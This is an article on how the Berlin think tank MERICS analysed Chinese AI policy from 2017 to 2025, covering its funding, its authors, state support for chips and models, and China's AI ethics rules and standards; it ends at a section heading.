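# MERICS analysis of Chinese AI policy and technology, 2017 to 2025

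## The institute, its authors and the Chinese policies they followed

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) is a non-profit think tank in Berlin that studies contemporary China and its relations with Europe. Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set it up in November 2013 and remains its only shareholder. Its analysts have followed Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) since the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017. They write mainly for European governments, companies and researchers. Their work on AI bears on three disputed questions: how far the state drives China's progress, whether Chinese rules and standards give Europe grounds to cooperate, and how Europe should handle its research and business ties with China.

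By its tenth anniversary, the institute had more than 40 employees from about 15 countries and an office in Brussels, according to MERICS's *Getting China right* (2023). It has had three directors. Sebastian Heilmann, a political economist, ran it for the first five years, then returned to a professorship at the University of Trier. Frank Pieke took over in August 2018, and Mikko Huotari has led the institute since 2020.

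### Money and independence

Stiftung Mercator gave MERICS 33 million euros in the institute's first ten years and has promised another 12 million for 2024 to 2028. It was the sole funder until 2018. The institute then sought other funders, according to MERICS's *Advisory Board*, and most of those it names for 2024 are public bodies.

MERICS's *Transparency* reports a 2024 budget of 3.96 million euros, with Stiftung Mercator supplying 52.6 percent of the funding. That year the German government decided to add an institutional grant of 500,000 euros a year, about an eighth of the 2024 budget. France and Japan also support the research. Fifty-six member organisations, 32 public and 24 private, paid about 240,000 euros for what the institute calls privileged access to its expertise. The private members paid about 132,000 euros of this, or 3 percent of the budget.

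Two German ministries have paid for much of the institute's work on AI. The Federal Foreign Office supported *AI Entanglements*, a study of European-Chinese collaboration (Arcesati, Chang and colleagues, 2023). The research ministry pays for the China Tech Observatory, a three-year project on six fields of technology, including AI and semiconductors. MERICS (2024) put the grant at around 460,000 euros when the project began in September 2024. Spread over three years, that is roughly 4 percent of the institute's annual budget.

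MERICS's *Governance* sets out the institute's principles on editorial independence. Under these principles, the institute turns down money from funders who want to control the direction, content or findings of its research, and it "retains sole editorial control over its ideas and products". Its agreements with funders may not fix a result or policy position in advance. The institute also says that it does not lobby to influence specific legislation, although it has been listed in the German Lobby Register since March 2022 and advises the German parliament and government.

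These principles cover what analysts conclude more than which questions they ask, and the funders' interests are plain enough in the questions. Bettina Stark-Watzinger, the research minister in 2024, welcomed the observatory as a help in assessing "the risks of cooperation with China". A Foreign Office official, Frank Hartmann, sits on the institute's advisory board. Much of the AI work therefore started from a government's need for advice, but none of this shows that a ministry shaped a finding. In work funded by the Foreign Office, Arcesati and colleagues judged it unrealistic to cut AI ties broadly.

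Stark-Watzinger also called China a "competitor and systemic rival" in science. The phrase comes from the EU, which in March 2019 described China as simultaneously a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival that promotes a different model of government. These labels framed European debate for most of the period in which MERICS wrote about AI. More recently, the EU Council has called China a "critical long-term strategic challenge" and a "key enabler" of Russia's war on Ukraine. According to CHOICE's *The Evolution of the EU and NATO Discourse on China* (2026), this newer wording overshadows the three labels.

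### Sanctions and access to China

On 22 March 2021 China's foreign ministry announced sanctions on ten Europeans and four European institutions, including MERICS. It was retaliating for EU sanctions on Chinese officials over human rights abuses in Xinjiang, and it accused its targets of harming China's sovereignty and spreading lies. MERICS (2021) rejected the allegations and said it would go on "presenting fact-based analysis". In SWP's *Statement by European Research Institute Directors* (2021), heads of other institutes pointed out that Beijing had sanctioned researchers who study China as well as politicians and officials.

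In practice, the sanctions barred the institute's staff from entering China. In an interview for Table.Media's *Mikko Huotari* (2023), the director said it was "not foreseeable" when staff could travel there again. In April 2025 Beijing lifted its sanctions on members of the European Parliament but not those on MERICS, which critics pointed out in Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025). Huotari was able to visit China in July 2025, so the ban had been at least partly eased. For more than four years, then, the institute's staff wrote their work on Chinese AI, including *AI Entanglements*, without being able to visit the laboratories, companies and ministries concerned.

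Chinese authorities have also been publishing less, which makes research harder for everyone who studies China from abroad, sanctioned or not. MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* reports that the State Council made public 88 percent of its top-level documents in 2015 and 68 percent in 2022. Restrictions appeared to be growing fastest in technology policy. The Ministry of Science and Technology, for instance, kept secret its five-year plan for science and innovation, due out in 2022. China's disclosure regulations also don't cover organs of the Communist Party, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator behind most of the country's AI rules.

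The study attributes the trend mainly to geopolitical tension, and to a lesser extent to technical faults and privacy rules. It also warns that many of the documents still online are there because they serve a political interest of the authorities, so an analyst has to know what is missing as well as what is there. This warning applies to the institute's own AI work.

### The authors

Kristin Shi-Kupfer's background is in politics and the media. She reported from Beijing for Austrian and German outlets between 2007 and 2011, then headed a MERICS research area from 2013 until September 2020. The University of Trier's *Prof. Dr. Kristin Shi-Kupfer* gives the area's name as "Politics, Society and Media", while MERICS's *Kristin Shi-Kupfer* gives it as "Public Policy and Society". She is now professor of sinology at Trier and a senior associate fellow at MERICS. She left the institute's staff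 before China had binding rules on algorithms and before the United States restricted chip sales, so her writing from her years there deals more with plans and ambitions than with their results.

Rebecca Arcesati has worked on AI governance and technology policy for longer than anyone else now on the team. According to an early biography at ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, Arcesati was then a junior analyst with a master's in law from Peking University, working on the link between China's foreign policy and its domestic technology policies. By 2024 Arcesati was a lead analyst covering AI regulation.

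Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau studies the innovation system as a whole, including research funding, universities, laboratories and the ministries that steer them. Before MERICS, he set up the research portfolio on education, science and innovation at China Policy, a Beijing advisory company, and led it until December 2020. These details come from *Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau* (2025), a biography published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a US congressional advisory body, which lists him as head of the institute's program on science, technology and innovation. He wrote his doctoral dissertation on Chinese popular music.

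Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi cover the technology itself. Chang has a master's degree in computer science from MIT and worked as a senior software engineer on systems that take in and analyse text, according to MERICS's *Wendy Chang*. Hmaidi works on semiconductors, operating systems and internet infrastructure. She also leads the institute's data task force and was project lead of the China Tech Observatory at its launch, according to MERICS's *Antonia Hmaidi*. Chang, Hmaidi and Arcesati wrote the observatory's 2025 report on self-reliance in AI, which is the subject of MERICS's podcast episode *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*. Self-reliance, which is Beijing's aim, means producing critical technology without inputs that foreign governments can cut off.

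Job titles have since changed. MERICS's staff list, *Experts*, shows Arcesati and Hmaidi sharing the post of head of program, Groenewegen-Lau as a lead analyst and Chang as a senior analyst.

### How they work

The analysts rely mainly on Chinese-language documents. For the news items on MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the observatory's overview page, they draw on the CAC's announcements, the state news agency Xinhua and Chinese technology sites such as 36Kr. These documents usually show what the authorities want and have ordered, but they are weaker evidence of whether anyone complied, so the analysts have also used data and interviews.

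*AI Entanglements* is the fullest example. Arcesati and colleagues used keywords to find AI papers in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. They counted a paper as European-Chinese if it had at least one author affiliated with an institution headquartered in Europe and at least one affiliated with an institution headquartered in mainland China or Hong Kong. For investment, they used Crunchbase, a commercial database on company finance. They also researched selected laboratories using open sources and approached about 40 practitioners and experts, eight of whom agreed to anonymous interviews.

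This method has considerable limits, and the authors list most of them. They left out patents. Papers tend to underrepresent hardware and may miss research inside companies, and a keyword search can overlook a new field that does not yet have settled terms. The collection covers only papers in English, while roughly 80 percent of Chinese-authored papers in 2020 appeared only in Chinese-language journals. Authors are located by affiliation rather than nationality, so a Chinese doctoral student in Munich counts as a European author. The counts measure how much the two sides work together, not the quality of the results. The eight interviews illustrate the data but are too few to correct for any of these limits.

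Groenewegen-Lau has relied more on companies. The first two reports in a three-part series on corporate innovation, also funded by the research ministry, used surveys and interviews with member companies of the EU Chamber of Commerce in China. The third, *The trade-offs of innovating in China in times of global technology rivalry* (Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter, 2025), added a two-day conference in Berlin with company representatives and industry associations. Firms with operations in China know things that databases don't contain, but they also have investments there to protect.

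MERICS publishes its work as short comments on current events, briefs, long reports and podcasts. IGCC's *China's AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization* (2024) belongs to a series that MERICS organised with this University of California institute, and it grew out of a conference in Berlin in September 2023. One of its topics is the "whole-of-nation" approach to AI models, in which the Chinese state pools public and private resources behind a chosen technology. MERICS's output has not slowed since 2025. Its *Industrial Policy and Technology* includes an April 2026 report on AI in robotics by Chang, Arcesati and Altynay Junusova.

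### The 2017 plan and what followed

The policies begin with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017. Two of its targets matter most for later argument. By 2025 China was to have a first set of laws and ethical norms for AI. By 2030 it was to lead the world in the field, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about 150 billion US dollars at the exchange rate of the time. Anyone can check whether the laws exist, and statisticians can measure the industry's size, though the result depends on which companies they count, but there is no agreed measure of world leadership.

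MERICS simplifies the AI stack, the set of layers from which developers build an AI system, to three layers: chips at the bottom, then machine learning frameworks (the software programmers use to build and train models), then the models with their applications. Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad. Here the term mainly refers to American limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These controls affect the bottom layer, where few companies compete and China depends most on foreign designs.

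Most of the dates below, from 2020 on, come from the timeline that MERICS keeps on its overview page.

- July 2017: The State Council issues the AI plan.
- March 2019: The EU describes China as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival.
- March 2020: Huawei releases its framework MindSpore as open source, while China tries to depend less on those of Google and Meta.
- December 2021: The CAC and three other agencies issue rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022. Companies must file their algorithms for review.
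- August 2022: The online portal for these filings opens. Regulators later use the same system for generative AI.
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of the chips and other hardware that Chinese firms need to train AI.
- November 2022: China issues rules on synthetic content, out of concern about deepfakes.
- March 2023: The search company Baidu announces ERNIE Bot, a chatbot built on a large language model (an AI model that learns from large amounts of text and generates text).
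- July 2023: China issues interim measures for generative AI, in force from August. Public chatbots and the models beneath them must pass a review.
- August 2023: The CAC clears ERNIE Bot and ten other models for release. Chinese scholars publish recommendations for a comprehensive AI law.
- October 2023: China restricts access to Hugging Face, the main international platform for sharing open models.
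- November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on AI safety in Britain.
- March 2024: The government proposes an "AI+" initiative to bring AI into the wider economy.
- July 2024: The Communist Party's Central Committee mentions future oversight mechanisms for AI safety.
- December 2024: Washington tightens its controls on chipmaking equipment and adds restrictions on memory chips.
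- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. It rivals OpenAI's o1 at reasoning tasks, and shares in the chip designer Nvidia lose nearly 17 percent in a day. A state-backed AI fund of 60 billion yuan starts in the same month.
- March 2025: China prepares a state guidance fund of 1 trillion yuan for advanced technology firms.
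- April 2025: Xi Jinping, at a Politburo study session, calls for an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software.
- August 2025: The State Council introduces AI Plus, a ten-year plan for spreading AI through the economy and society by 2035.
- December 2025: The CAC proposes rules to protect children who use chatbots.

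## How far the Chinese state drives AI progress, from the 2017 plan to chips and language models

Between 2018 and 2025, MERICS's analysts moved from urging Europe to match China's ambition in AI to warning it against copying China's methods. Much of this shift came about because American export controls turned their attention from how much China was spending to whether it could do without foreign chips. The shift is also partly due to the analysts changing their minds about what state funding can achieve.

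### Early calls for a bolder Europe

In April 2018 the European Commission published a blueprint for a European AI strategy. Rebecca Arcesati, Caroline Meinhardt, Michael Laha and Václav Kopecký responded in MERICS's *Europe's AI strategy is no match for China's drive for global dominance*. They were most struck by China's ambition. The 2017 AI plan had led provinces and cities to compete to promise the most money, and companies could also count on lenient regulation and data from nearly 800 million internet users. They described the plan as a "wish list" that named the technologies the government considered essential without narrowly restricting researchers or entrepreneurs.

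They did not think this was efficient. Like earlier industrial policy, it would "waste vast amounts of resources", and it did not guarantee breakthroughs. But they noted that it got officials, academics and companies working on one mission, and thought Europe could borrow some of the tactics, such as tax incentives for companies and cash rewards for researchers.

Their most memorable number was a fund of 100 billion yuan, about 13 billion euros, that the city of Tianjin was planning. The closest EU equivalent is the 20 billion euros that the Commission hoped to help generate by the end of 2020, since both figures combine public and private money. Comparing Tianjin's fund with the Commission's own AI investment, which was rising to 1.5 billion euros, would exaggerate the gap to almost nine to one. It is still remarkable that one city planned to raise two thirds of the EU's figure, though Tianjin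 may never have spent the money.

According to Stiftung Mercator's *MERICS Economic Indicators*, 18 provinces and municipalities had drawn up AI plans by mid-April 2018, and their combined targets far exceeded the national ones. The plans show that local officials respond quickly to a signal from Beijing. They are weaker evidence of progress, because targets are easy to announce and all 18 governments were trying to build the same industry.

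Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg (2019), in *China's Digital Rise*, described how the state influences companies. The Communist Party sets up committees inside them. The government names some firms to a "national team", gives them privileged access to public contracts and credit, and sometimes buys 1 to 2 percent of a listed company as "special management shares". The government also kept foreign competitors out of the home market, which helped Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent grow. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg thought China was on track to lead in AI by purely quantitative measures, and cited 30,000 patent filings in 2018, 2.5 times the American number.

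Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg also mention Tianjin's fund in this study, but they are slightly inconsistent about its source. In one passage they describe the money as the city's own plan, and in another as funding that China had pledged to the city, which mistakes a local announcement for a national commitment.

Still, they listed dependence on foreign chips as a key weakness and recalled that a temporary American export ban in 2018 had forced the telecoms company ZTE to halt major operations. They also reported that some Chinese experts feared an "AI bubble" because the government was investing too much and allocating the money badly. The institute had published these doubts about chips and waste by April 2019, and it raised both again in later work.

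Analysts elsewhere had already explained the progress differently. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), an essay by two specialists on Chinese technology for the Washington think tank New America, pointed out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. If so, the 2017 plan added to a boom that private companies had started, and comparing government strategies misses much of what Europe lacked.

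### Doubts about concentrating the nation's resources

By 2024, MERICS analysts were looking less at what Beijing announced and more at whether it could carry out its plans. *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (Groenewegen-Lau, 2024) examines the whole-of-nation system, which pools resources and is modeled on the Mao-era effort that gave China nuclear weapons and missiles. Xi Jinping set up a Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023 to oversee the new version.

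Groenewegen-Lau found no public sign that Beijing had chosen which technologies to concentrate resources on. The government never published the plan that should have set out its priorities for 2021 to 2035. Barry Naughton, Siwen Xiao and Yaosheng Xu pieced together a list of around 50 technologies from what was available, but Groenewegen-Lau considered these too many and too broad to amount to concentration. He also saw no clear priorities in data on research funding, investment, publications and patents. A secret shortlist may exist, especially as the authorities have grown more secretive about technology policy, but those data would be harder to hide.

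Groenewegen-Lau thought China's main weakness was in turning research into new products. Its researchers produce many highly cited papers, and its manufacturers are very good at scaling up proven products, but companies avoid risky basic research because they regard it as the state's job. The government has tried to close the gap, for instance by pairing companies with laboratories, but it is also centralising control, which slows things down. He noted that productivity has not grown in line with China's papers and patents. Many other things affect productivity, so this is suggestive at best.

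In an April 2024 brief for IGCC, Arcesati looked at how the same system works in AI. Peng Cheng Lab, which Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen founded in 2018, was building a "China Computing Net" with Huawei. The network is meant to link supercomputers and data centres across the country so that developers can buy computing power the way households buy electricity. It can combine different kinds of chips, which is useful when export controls make the best ones scarce. The lab's infrastructure had already helped Huawei develop its PanGu language models.

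Arcesati thought it too early to judge such projects, but wondered whether rival companies would share their resources. Waste was another worry. By March 2023 more than 30 cities were building or planning AI computing centres. Even the head of China's National Data Administration urged local governments to avoid "blind and disorderly" construction. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi (2025) reported in *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* that up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources stood unused.

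### Chips: the most money and the weakest results

Chang and colleagues' main contribution was to examine the state's role in each layer of the AI stack. They found the heaviest support at the bottom, in chips. In 2014 Beijing launched the "Big Fund", a state investment fund for semiconductors. Its first phase was 139 billion yuan and its second 204 billion, and in 2024 the government announced a third phase of 340 billion. The three phases total 683 billion yuan, or more than 90 billion US dollars.

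The fund has had mixed results. Tsinghua Unigroup, a prominent chipmaker, collapsed. The memory maker YMTC and SMIC, China's most advanced contract manufacturer of processors, were among the winners. As of mid-2025, SMIC was the only Chinese company able to make 7-nanometre chips, which are well behind the world's best, and it could not make many. Huawei had access to up to 70 percent of SMIC's capacity, so other Chinese chip designers had to compete for the rest. Chinese suppliers could not yet provide high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that large models require. Because Huawei could not get a much better processor made, it packaged two of its 910B chips together as the 910C.

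Huawei's 910B roughly matched Nvidia's A100 in specifications, but Huawei's chips crashed often. Switching to them was also difficult because most developers had written their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. DeepSeek considered even the 910C inadequate for training.

Chang and colleagues put 2024 sales in China at more than 1 million H20 chips for Nvidia and 200,000 AI chips for Huawei. The H20 is weak enough that Washington permitted its export. The figures come from a Reuters article of 24 May 2024, so they cannot be final counts for the year. The ratio reflects SMIC's limited capacity to make chips for Huawei as well as customers' preferences.

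### Frameworks: free American software

In the middle layer, the government leaves most of the work to large companies. Baidu published its framework PaddlePaddle in 2016, and a fair number of industrial users have adopted it. Huawei's MindSpore has done worse. Chang and colleagues searched Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site backed by the industry ministry, and found 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two leading frameworks, both American. Search counts are a crude measure, but Huawei develops MindSpore on Gitee, so the comparison should have favored it.

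An older survey supports the same conclusion. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding cites questionnaires from 1,578 Chinese students and researchers in computer vision. Of those with jobs in the field, more than 70 percent used PyTorch, while 6.5 percent had used a Chinese framework.

Chinese developers have little reason to switch as long as the American frameworks are free. Huawei itself joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2023 and writes extensions so that its chips work with PyTorch. Chang and colleagues thought Washington probably could not cut off access, because the licences are permissive. China's dependence on these frameworks is therefore much less dangerous than its dependence on chips.

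### Language models: little direct support

At the top of the AI stack, local governments help mainly with vouchers for computing power, which typically cover 20 to 50 percent of a company's costs. Shenzhen offers the most, up to 500 million yuan a year in total for all companies. Chang and colleagues call this "not insignificant", but it is small compared with the funding for chips.

The results are much better, though. In March 2025, five of the top 20 models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' blind votes, were Chinese, and DeepSeek-R1 was sixth. A hedge fund backs DeepSeek, which says it trained R1 on only 2,048 Nvidia chips. Others think it had many more. Chang and colleagues concluded that private companies that start with few state connections are often the most disruptive, and that attempts to bend AI developers to nationalist aims "rarely bear fruit".

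This comparison between layers cannot show that state funding fails. Beijing spends most where the task is hardest and most expensive, so chips would probably lag behind models even if the subsidies worked. Model developers also had help that chipmakers could not get. Meta published its LLaMA models, and several Chinese companies built on the same architecture.

The state can also play a large role when its subsidies are small. Chinese restrictions on foreign chatbots spared domestic companies from competing with the best of them in the Chinese market. Chinese universities trained most of DeepSeek's engineers, and the model developer Zhipu AI began at Tsinghua University. *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), judged that government support had played "a substantial role" in Chinese open-weight models but was not the only reason for their success.

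The state also has a large effect on AI progress when it restricts companies for some years and then loosens its control, even if it spends nothing. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, the party reasserted control over technology companies in the years up to 2022, then loosened restrictions until early 2025 to revive growth. DeepSeek became well known in the looser period. Chang and colleagues acknowledge the protected market and the state's encouragement of open-source software, but give both too little weight in their conclusion about private disruptors.

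### Waste and the measurement of self-reliance

The best case for state mobilisation is that it can succeed despite all the waste. Groenewegen-Lau himself credits earlier state megaprojects with the BeiDou satellite navigation system, Huawei's 5G technology and the C919 airliner, and he thinks Beijing has been far better at directing industry than at directing research. In AI, the obvious example is the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Its chips are worse than those from TSMC, Huawei's former Taiwanese supplier, but Huawei could turn to SMIC when Washington barred it from using TSMC.

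For a government that fears losing access to advanced chips, the relevant comparison is with having none. Losses on failed chipmakers and idle data centres are then something like an insurance premium. Chang and colleagues come close to this view when they write that China's model "prices in inefficiency in pursuit of strategic objectives". But defenders of this argument can call any loss a premium unless they say in advance how much protection the money should buy.

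China's technological self-reliance is hard to measure, as Ding (2023) explained in *Measuring China's Technological Self-Reliance Drive*. Analysts usually cite the goal of China making 70 percent of the chips it uses by 2025, and one forecast put the share at just 21 percent in 2026. But this measure includes chips from factories in China that belong to Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, none of which is committed to Beijing's aims. The United States would fail the same test, because it had 11 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2019 and accounted for 25 percent of chip sales. "Domestic" is also hard to define. An American citizen founded the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, mostly Taiwanese engineers led it, and Silicon Valley investors supported it.

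Ding's objection also applies to the 2025 study. Chang and colleagues say that China must produce all three layers of the stack to be self-sufficient, but they set no threshold for success. They judge chips mainly by performance and sales, frameworks by search results, and models by rankings, which measure a model's quality but not whether China could have built it alone. They call China "quite self-sufficient" in language models, although many of these use an American architecture and their developers still depend on American chips.

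### A change of view and a change of subject

Chang and colleagues advise Europe against "throwing massive resources at building a sovereign stack". They suggest that it use its plentiful industrial data to run smaller, specialised models and keep its niches in the semiconductor supply chain. They think data infrastructure probably needs the most urgent attention. This advice looks like a reversal of the position in the 2018 comment, although Arcesati's name is on both pieces.

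Much of the contrast comes from the question each publication addresses. The 2018 comment does not propose a sovereign stack. It calls for more support for start-ups, talent and sectors such as robotics, and in 2025 Chang and colleagues still wanted Europe to attract talent and build on its industrial strengths. The American export controls of October 2022 came between the two and gave MERICS something new to assess. According to *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, these controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance.

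The main change is in how MERICS judged waste. In 2018 it treated waste as an acceptable consequence of a mobilisation from which Europe could learn. In 2025 Chang and colleagues treated it as a reason not to follow China, whose government accepts inefficiency for the sake of its strategic aims. Groenewegen-Lau was even more pessimistic about China's prospects, judging by the title of his April 2025 comment for MERICS, "DeepSeek's success masks China's weakening innovation model". The collapse of Tsinghua Unigroup and the idle data centres are reasonable grounds for reconsidering. But Chang and colleagues do not discuss the earlier advice, so readers have to work out that it has changed.

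### How the judgements have fared in 2026

The verdict on chips has held up so far. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20, and Beijing allowed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to order some 400,000 of them. Chang, writing in MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, called this "a reality check for its AI chip ambitions", because the leading companies still needed Nvidia to keep pace.

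Despite the approval, the three companies had not yet placed orders in early 2026, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy*, and Beijing was considering a quota of domestic chips for every H200 order. Chang also noted that the government was limiting imports and steering smaller companies to Chinese suppliers. This gives Huawei and its rival Cambricon some of the protection at home that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had as they grew, so the gap in chips could narrow even while the best companies keep buying from Nvidia.

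The 2025 judgement that China was "closing in on the US" in AI models now looks cautious. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* found that the Chinese models released around Lunar New Year 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American models of the time, at about a tenth of the price. Companies abroad are also using Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

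In a June 2026 comment for MERICS, Chang observed that Chinese developers often earn nothing directly from foreign use of their models, because the platforms that host the models take the profits. Chang nevertheless thought cheap, widely available models could help China stay in the competition. Open-weight models have thus become a commercial strategy with an uncertain return, and some developers may come to need outside money.

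Gruzer (2026), in *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan*, describes a state venture capital fund of 1 trillion yuan for AI, robotics and other emerging technologies. The fund could make the finding that models and applications get little direct support outdated. Chang and colleagues had reported that American venture investment in China fell from 14.4 billion US dollars in 2018 to 1.3 billion in 2022, and that experienced investors were warning in private that state capital could slow innovation. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, cautioned in February 2026 that Beijing's full commitment to AI did not guarantee success.

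Beijing could also withdraw its political support for open models. Chang and colleagues warned in 2025 that this support was "not a given", pointing to reported travel restrictions on some DeepSeek employees. Stanford HAI also saw no guarantee that it would continue. The strategy Chang described in June 2026 needs at least Beijing's consent, because foreign developers can build on Chinese models only if Chinese companies are free to publish them.

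## Whether China's AI rules and standards give Europe grounds to cooperate

Once European companies build products on Chinese models, European regulators have reason to care how China governs the developers of those models. MERICS has argued since 2021 that Europe should talk to China about AI governance, but warily. Some analysts elsewhere are more hopeful, and others are more interested in learning from China's rules than in cooperating. Much of the dispute is about whether Europeans can work with Chinese institutions on technical safety without also helping with censorship and surveillance.

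### Ethical principles and their limits

Arcesati made MERICS's fullest argument in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, published in June 2021. She first showed that Beijing oversees the Chinese debate on AI ethics, but that companies and academics also contribute to it. In its 2017 national AI plan, the government promised laws and ethical norms by 2025. In 2019, the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight principles for "responsible AI". The ministry's seven-member expert committee included executives from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii, as well as academics such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute, led universities and companies in drafting another set of principles. Baidu, Tencent and Megvii published their own.

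Few companies had procedures for putting these principles into practice, though. Megvii was an exception, with an ethics committee to advise its board, but one person it listed as a member said he had never joined.

Arcesati acknowledged that other countries also have a gap between principles and practice. She thought it was wider in China because the Communist Party relies on AI to govern and puts political security above individual rights. AI companies depend on the state for support and often sell to it, so they have good reasons to supply the police and little power to refuse. Because the party regards stability as the highest collective good, it sees no contradiction in protecting most citizens from harmful algorithms while using AI against the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang, in the name of fighting terrorism.

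Arcesati concluded that Europe had to engage with China because Chinese companies were expanding abroad and gaining influence in standards bodies, but that it should treat Beijing's statements on ethics "with great caution". She wanted ethical guidelines for joint research, and export controls to prevent European technology from being used for unethical purposes such as surveillance. She also wanted the EU to hold Beijing to the G20's non-binding AI principles, which China had signed.

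### Healthcare, self-driving cars and policing

Of the three uses of AI the study examines, healthcare had the most rules, with about a dozen policies, standards and assessment criteria. Regulators mainly treated medical AI as medical equipment and checked its safety and data security. This left out other problems, such as systems that work less well for some social groups because of flawed training data. Technology companies had developed most of the systems, and the health system's ethics committees had no authority over them.

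Fatal accidents in China and abroad had made the Chinese government more careful about self-driving cars. In February 2020 its industrial planners dropped their earlier, more ambitious targets for market share, and regulators aimed to complete a basic set of safety standards by 2025. Baidu was one of 11 large international companies behind a white paper on applying existing car safety standards to automated driving. Arcesati named self-driving cars as an area where Europe and China could align their safety frameworks, which makes sense because the state, manufacturers and passengers all want to avoid crashes.

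In policing, by contrast, several video surveillance projects across China required software that could detect Uighurs, and even Alibaba had developed facial recognition that could do this. Arcesati stressed that the problem went well beyond biased algorithms. These systems single out an ethnic group on purpose, not because of a flaw, so making them more accurate would make them worse for the people they target.

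Arcesati's general advice to be cautious therefore fits some fields much better than others. It is still hard to apply field by field, as Megvii shows. The company helped advise the ministry on ethics and published its own principles, but it was also among the firms that Arcesati linked to software for tracking minorities. A European partner could agree with those principles and still end up working with a company that supplies the surveillance state.

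### Public pressure and online debate

Chinese citizens have won some restrictions on AI. In 2019 a man sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing facial recognition at its entrance, and won. In August of that year, users of the new face-swapping app ZAO objected almost immediately to its handling of their data, and regulators ordered the parent company to correct the problems. Soon afterwards the authorities required online services to review and label audio and video that they produce with deep learning, and banned using the technology for fake news.

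*Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) describes a third example. In 2018 Megvii drew heavy criticism online for a video of a system that monitored pupils' faces and emotions in class, and the education ministry then announced plans to regulate such applications. In all three cases people objected to what a business did. As Arcesati pointed out, China's data protection rules leave the government almost free to collect and use personal data for policing.

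Mao and Shi-Kupfer also measured the wider debate up to the end of 2020. They classified 395 articles on the messaging app WeChat, where nearly half the authors were researchers, and 372 posts on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site where about two thirds were members of the general public. On WeChat, 27 percent of the articles stressed the risks of AI and 7 percent its benefits. On Zhihu, 39 percent of the posts stressed the risks and 19 percent the benefits. The main worries on WeChat were legal responsibility, privacy and bias, while Zhihu users worried more about jobs and hardly mentioned privacy.

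Mao and Shi-Kupfer saw this as evidence against the common view that Chinese people are unusually positive about digital technology. Their sample is weak evidence for that, because they searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", and people who write about those topics are probably more worried than most. But it does show that Europeans have people to talk to, since authors on WeChat often cited the EU's ethics guidelines and some discussed how to apply them in Chinese schools and hospitals. Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, found similar concerns in 262 Chinese journal articles, where privacy was the most common issue.

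Censorship makes it hard to tell why some topics are missing from this debate. When WeChat authors discussed bias, most of their examples were foreign, such as Amazon's recruiting software. The only Chinese examples were shopping platforms that charged customers different prices. The authors may have left out police surveillance because it didn't concern them or because censorship deterred them.

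### Technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification for building, testing or describing a technology. In 2018 the Chinese Electronics Standards Institute published a white paper on AI standardisation that recommended three ethical considerations: human interest, liability, and the consistency of rights and responsibilities. Arcesati saw the paper as reflecting the government's wish to use standards to govern AI at home and abroad. Beijing hosted the first meeting of an influential international committee on AI standards, and Chinese companies joined ethics projects at leading standards bodies.

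One risk for Europe is that surveillance spreads through standards. Citing leaked documents, the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* reports that ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned China Telecom have proposed standards for facial recognition and video monitoring at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Developing countries often adopt the agency's standards as policy, so the companies could help write the rules for the markets they export to.

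*The tech standards that shape the future*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China has largely played by the rules and gained influence in standard-setting because its companies are strong and their technology is good. It mentions coordinated voting for Chinese proposals but treats it as an exception. Clingendael, a Dutch institute, puts more weight on state planning. It describes how China has aligned companies, state institutions and diplomacy behind its standards since 2018, while the EU has failed to keep pace. Both explanations suggest that Europe needs to send more engineers to the standards committees, whatever it thinks of China's intentions.

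John Seaman of the French institute Ifri argued that Europe and China need common standards to cooperate on AI safety at all. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU* summarises his proposals that countries develop these standards in established forums such as ISO/IEC, the main international standards organisations, and clarify how far foreign companies may take part in domestic standard-setting. Europe has some leverage. MERICS's *Competing with China in the digital age* suggested making access to European technology conditional, since China needs European know-how in fields such as intelligent manufacturing.

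European experts could also influence Chinese law by helping to improve Chinese standards, because China often tries out an approach as a voluntary standard and may later make it binding. Chinese companies could likewise influence European rules through standards work, because EU law relies on technical standards to spell out what AI products must do.

### What the binding rules require

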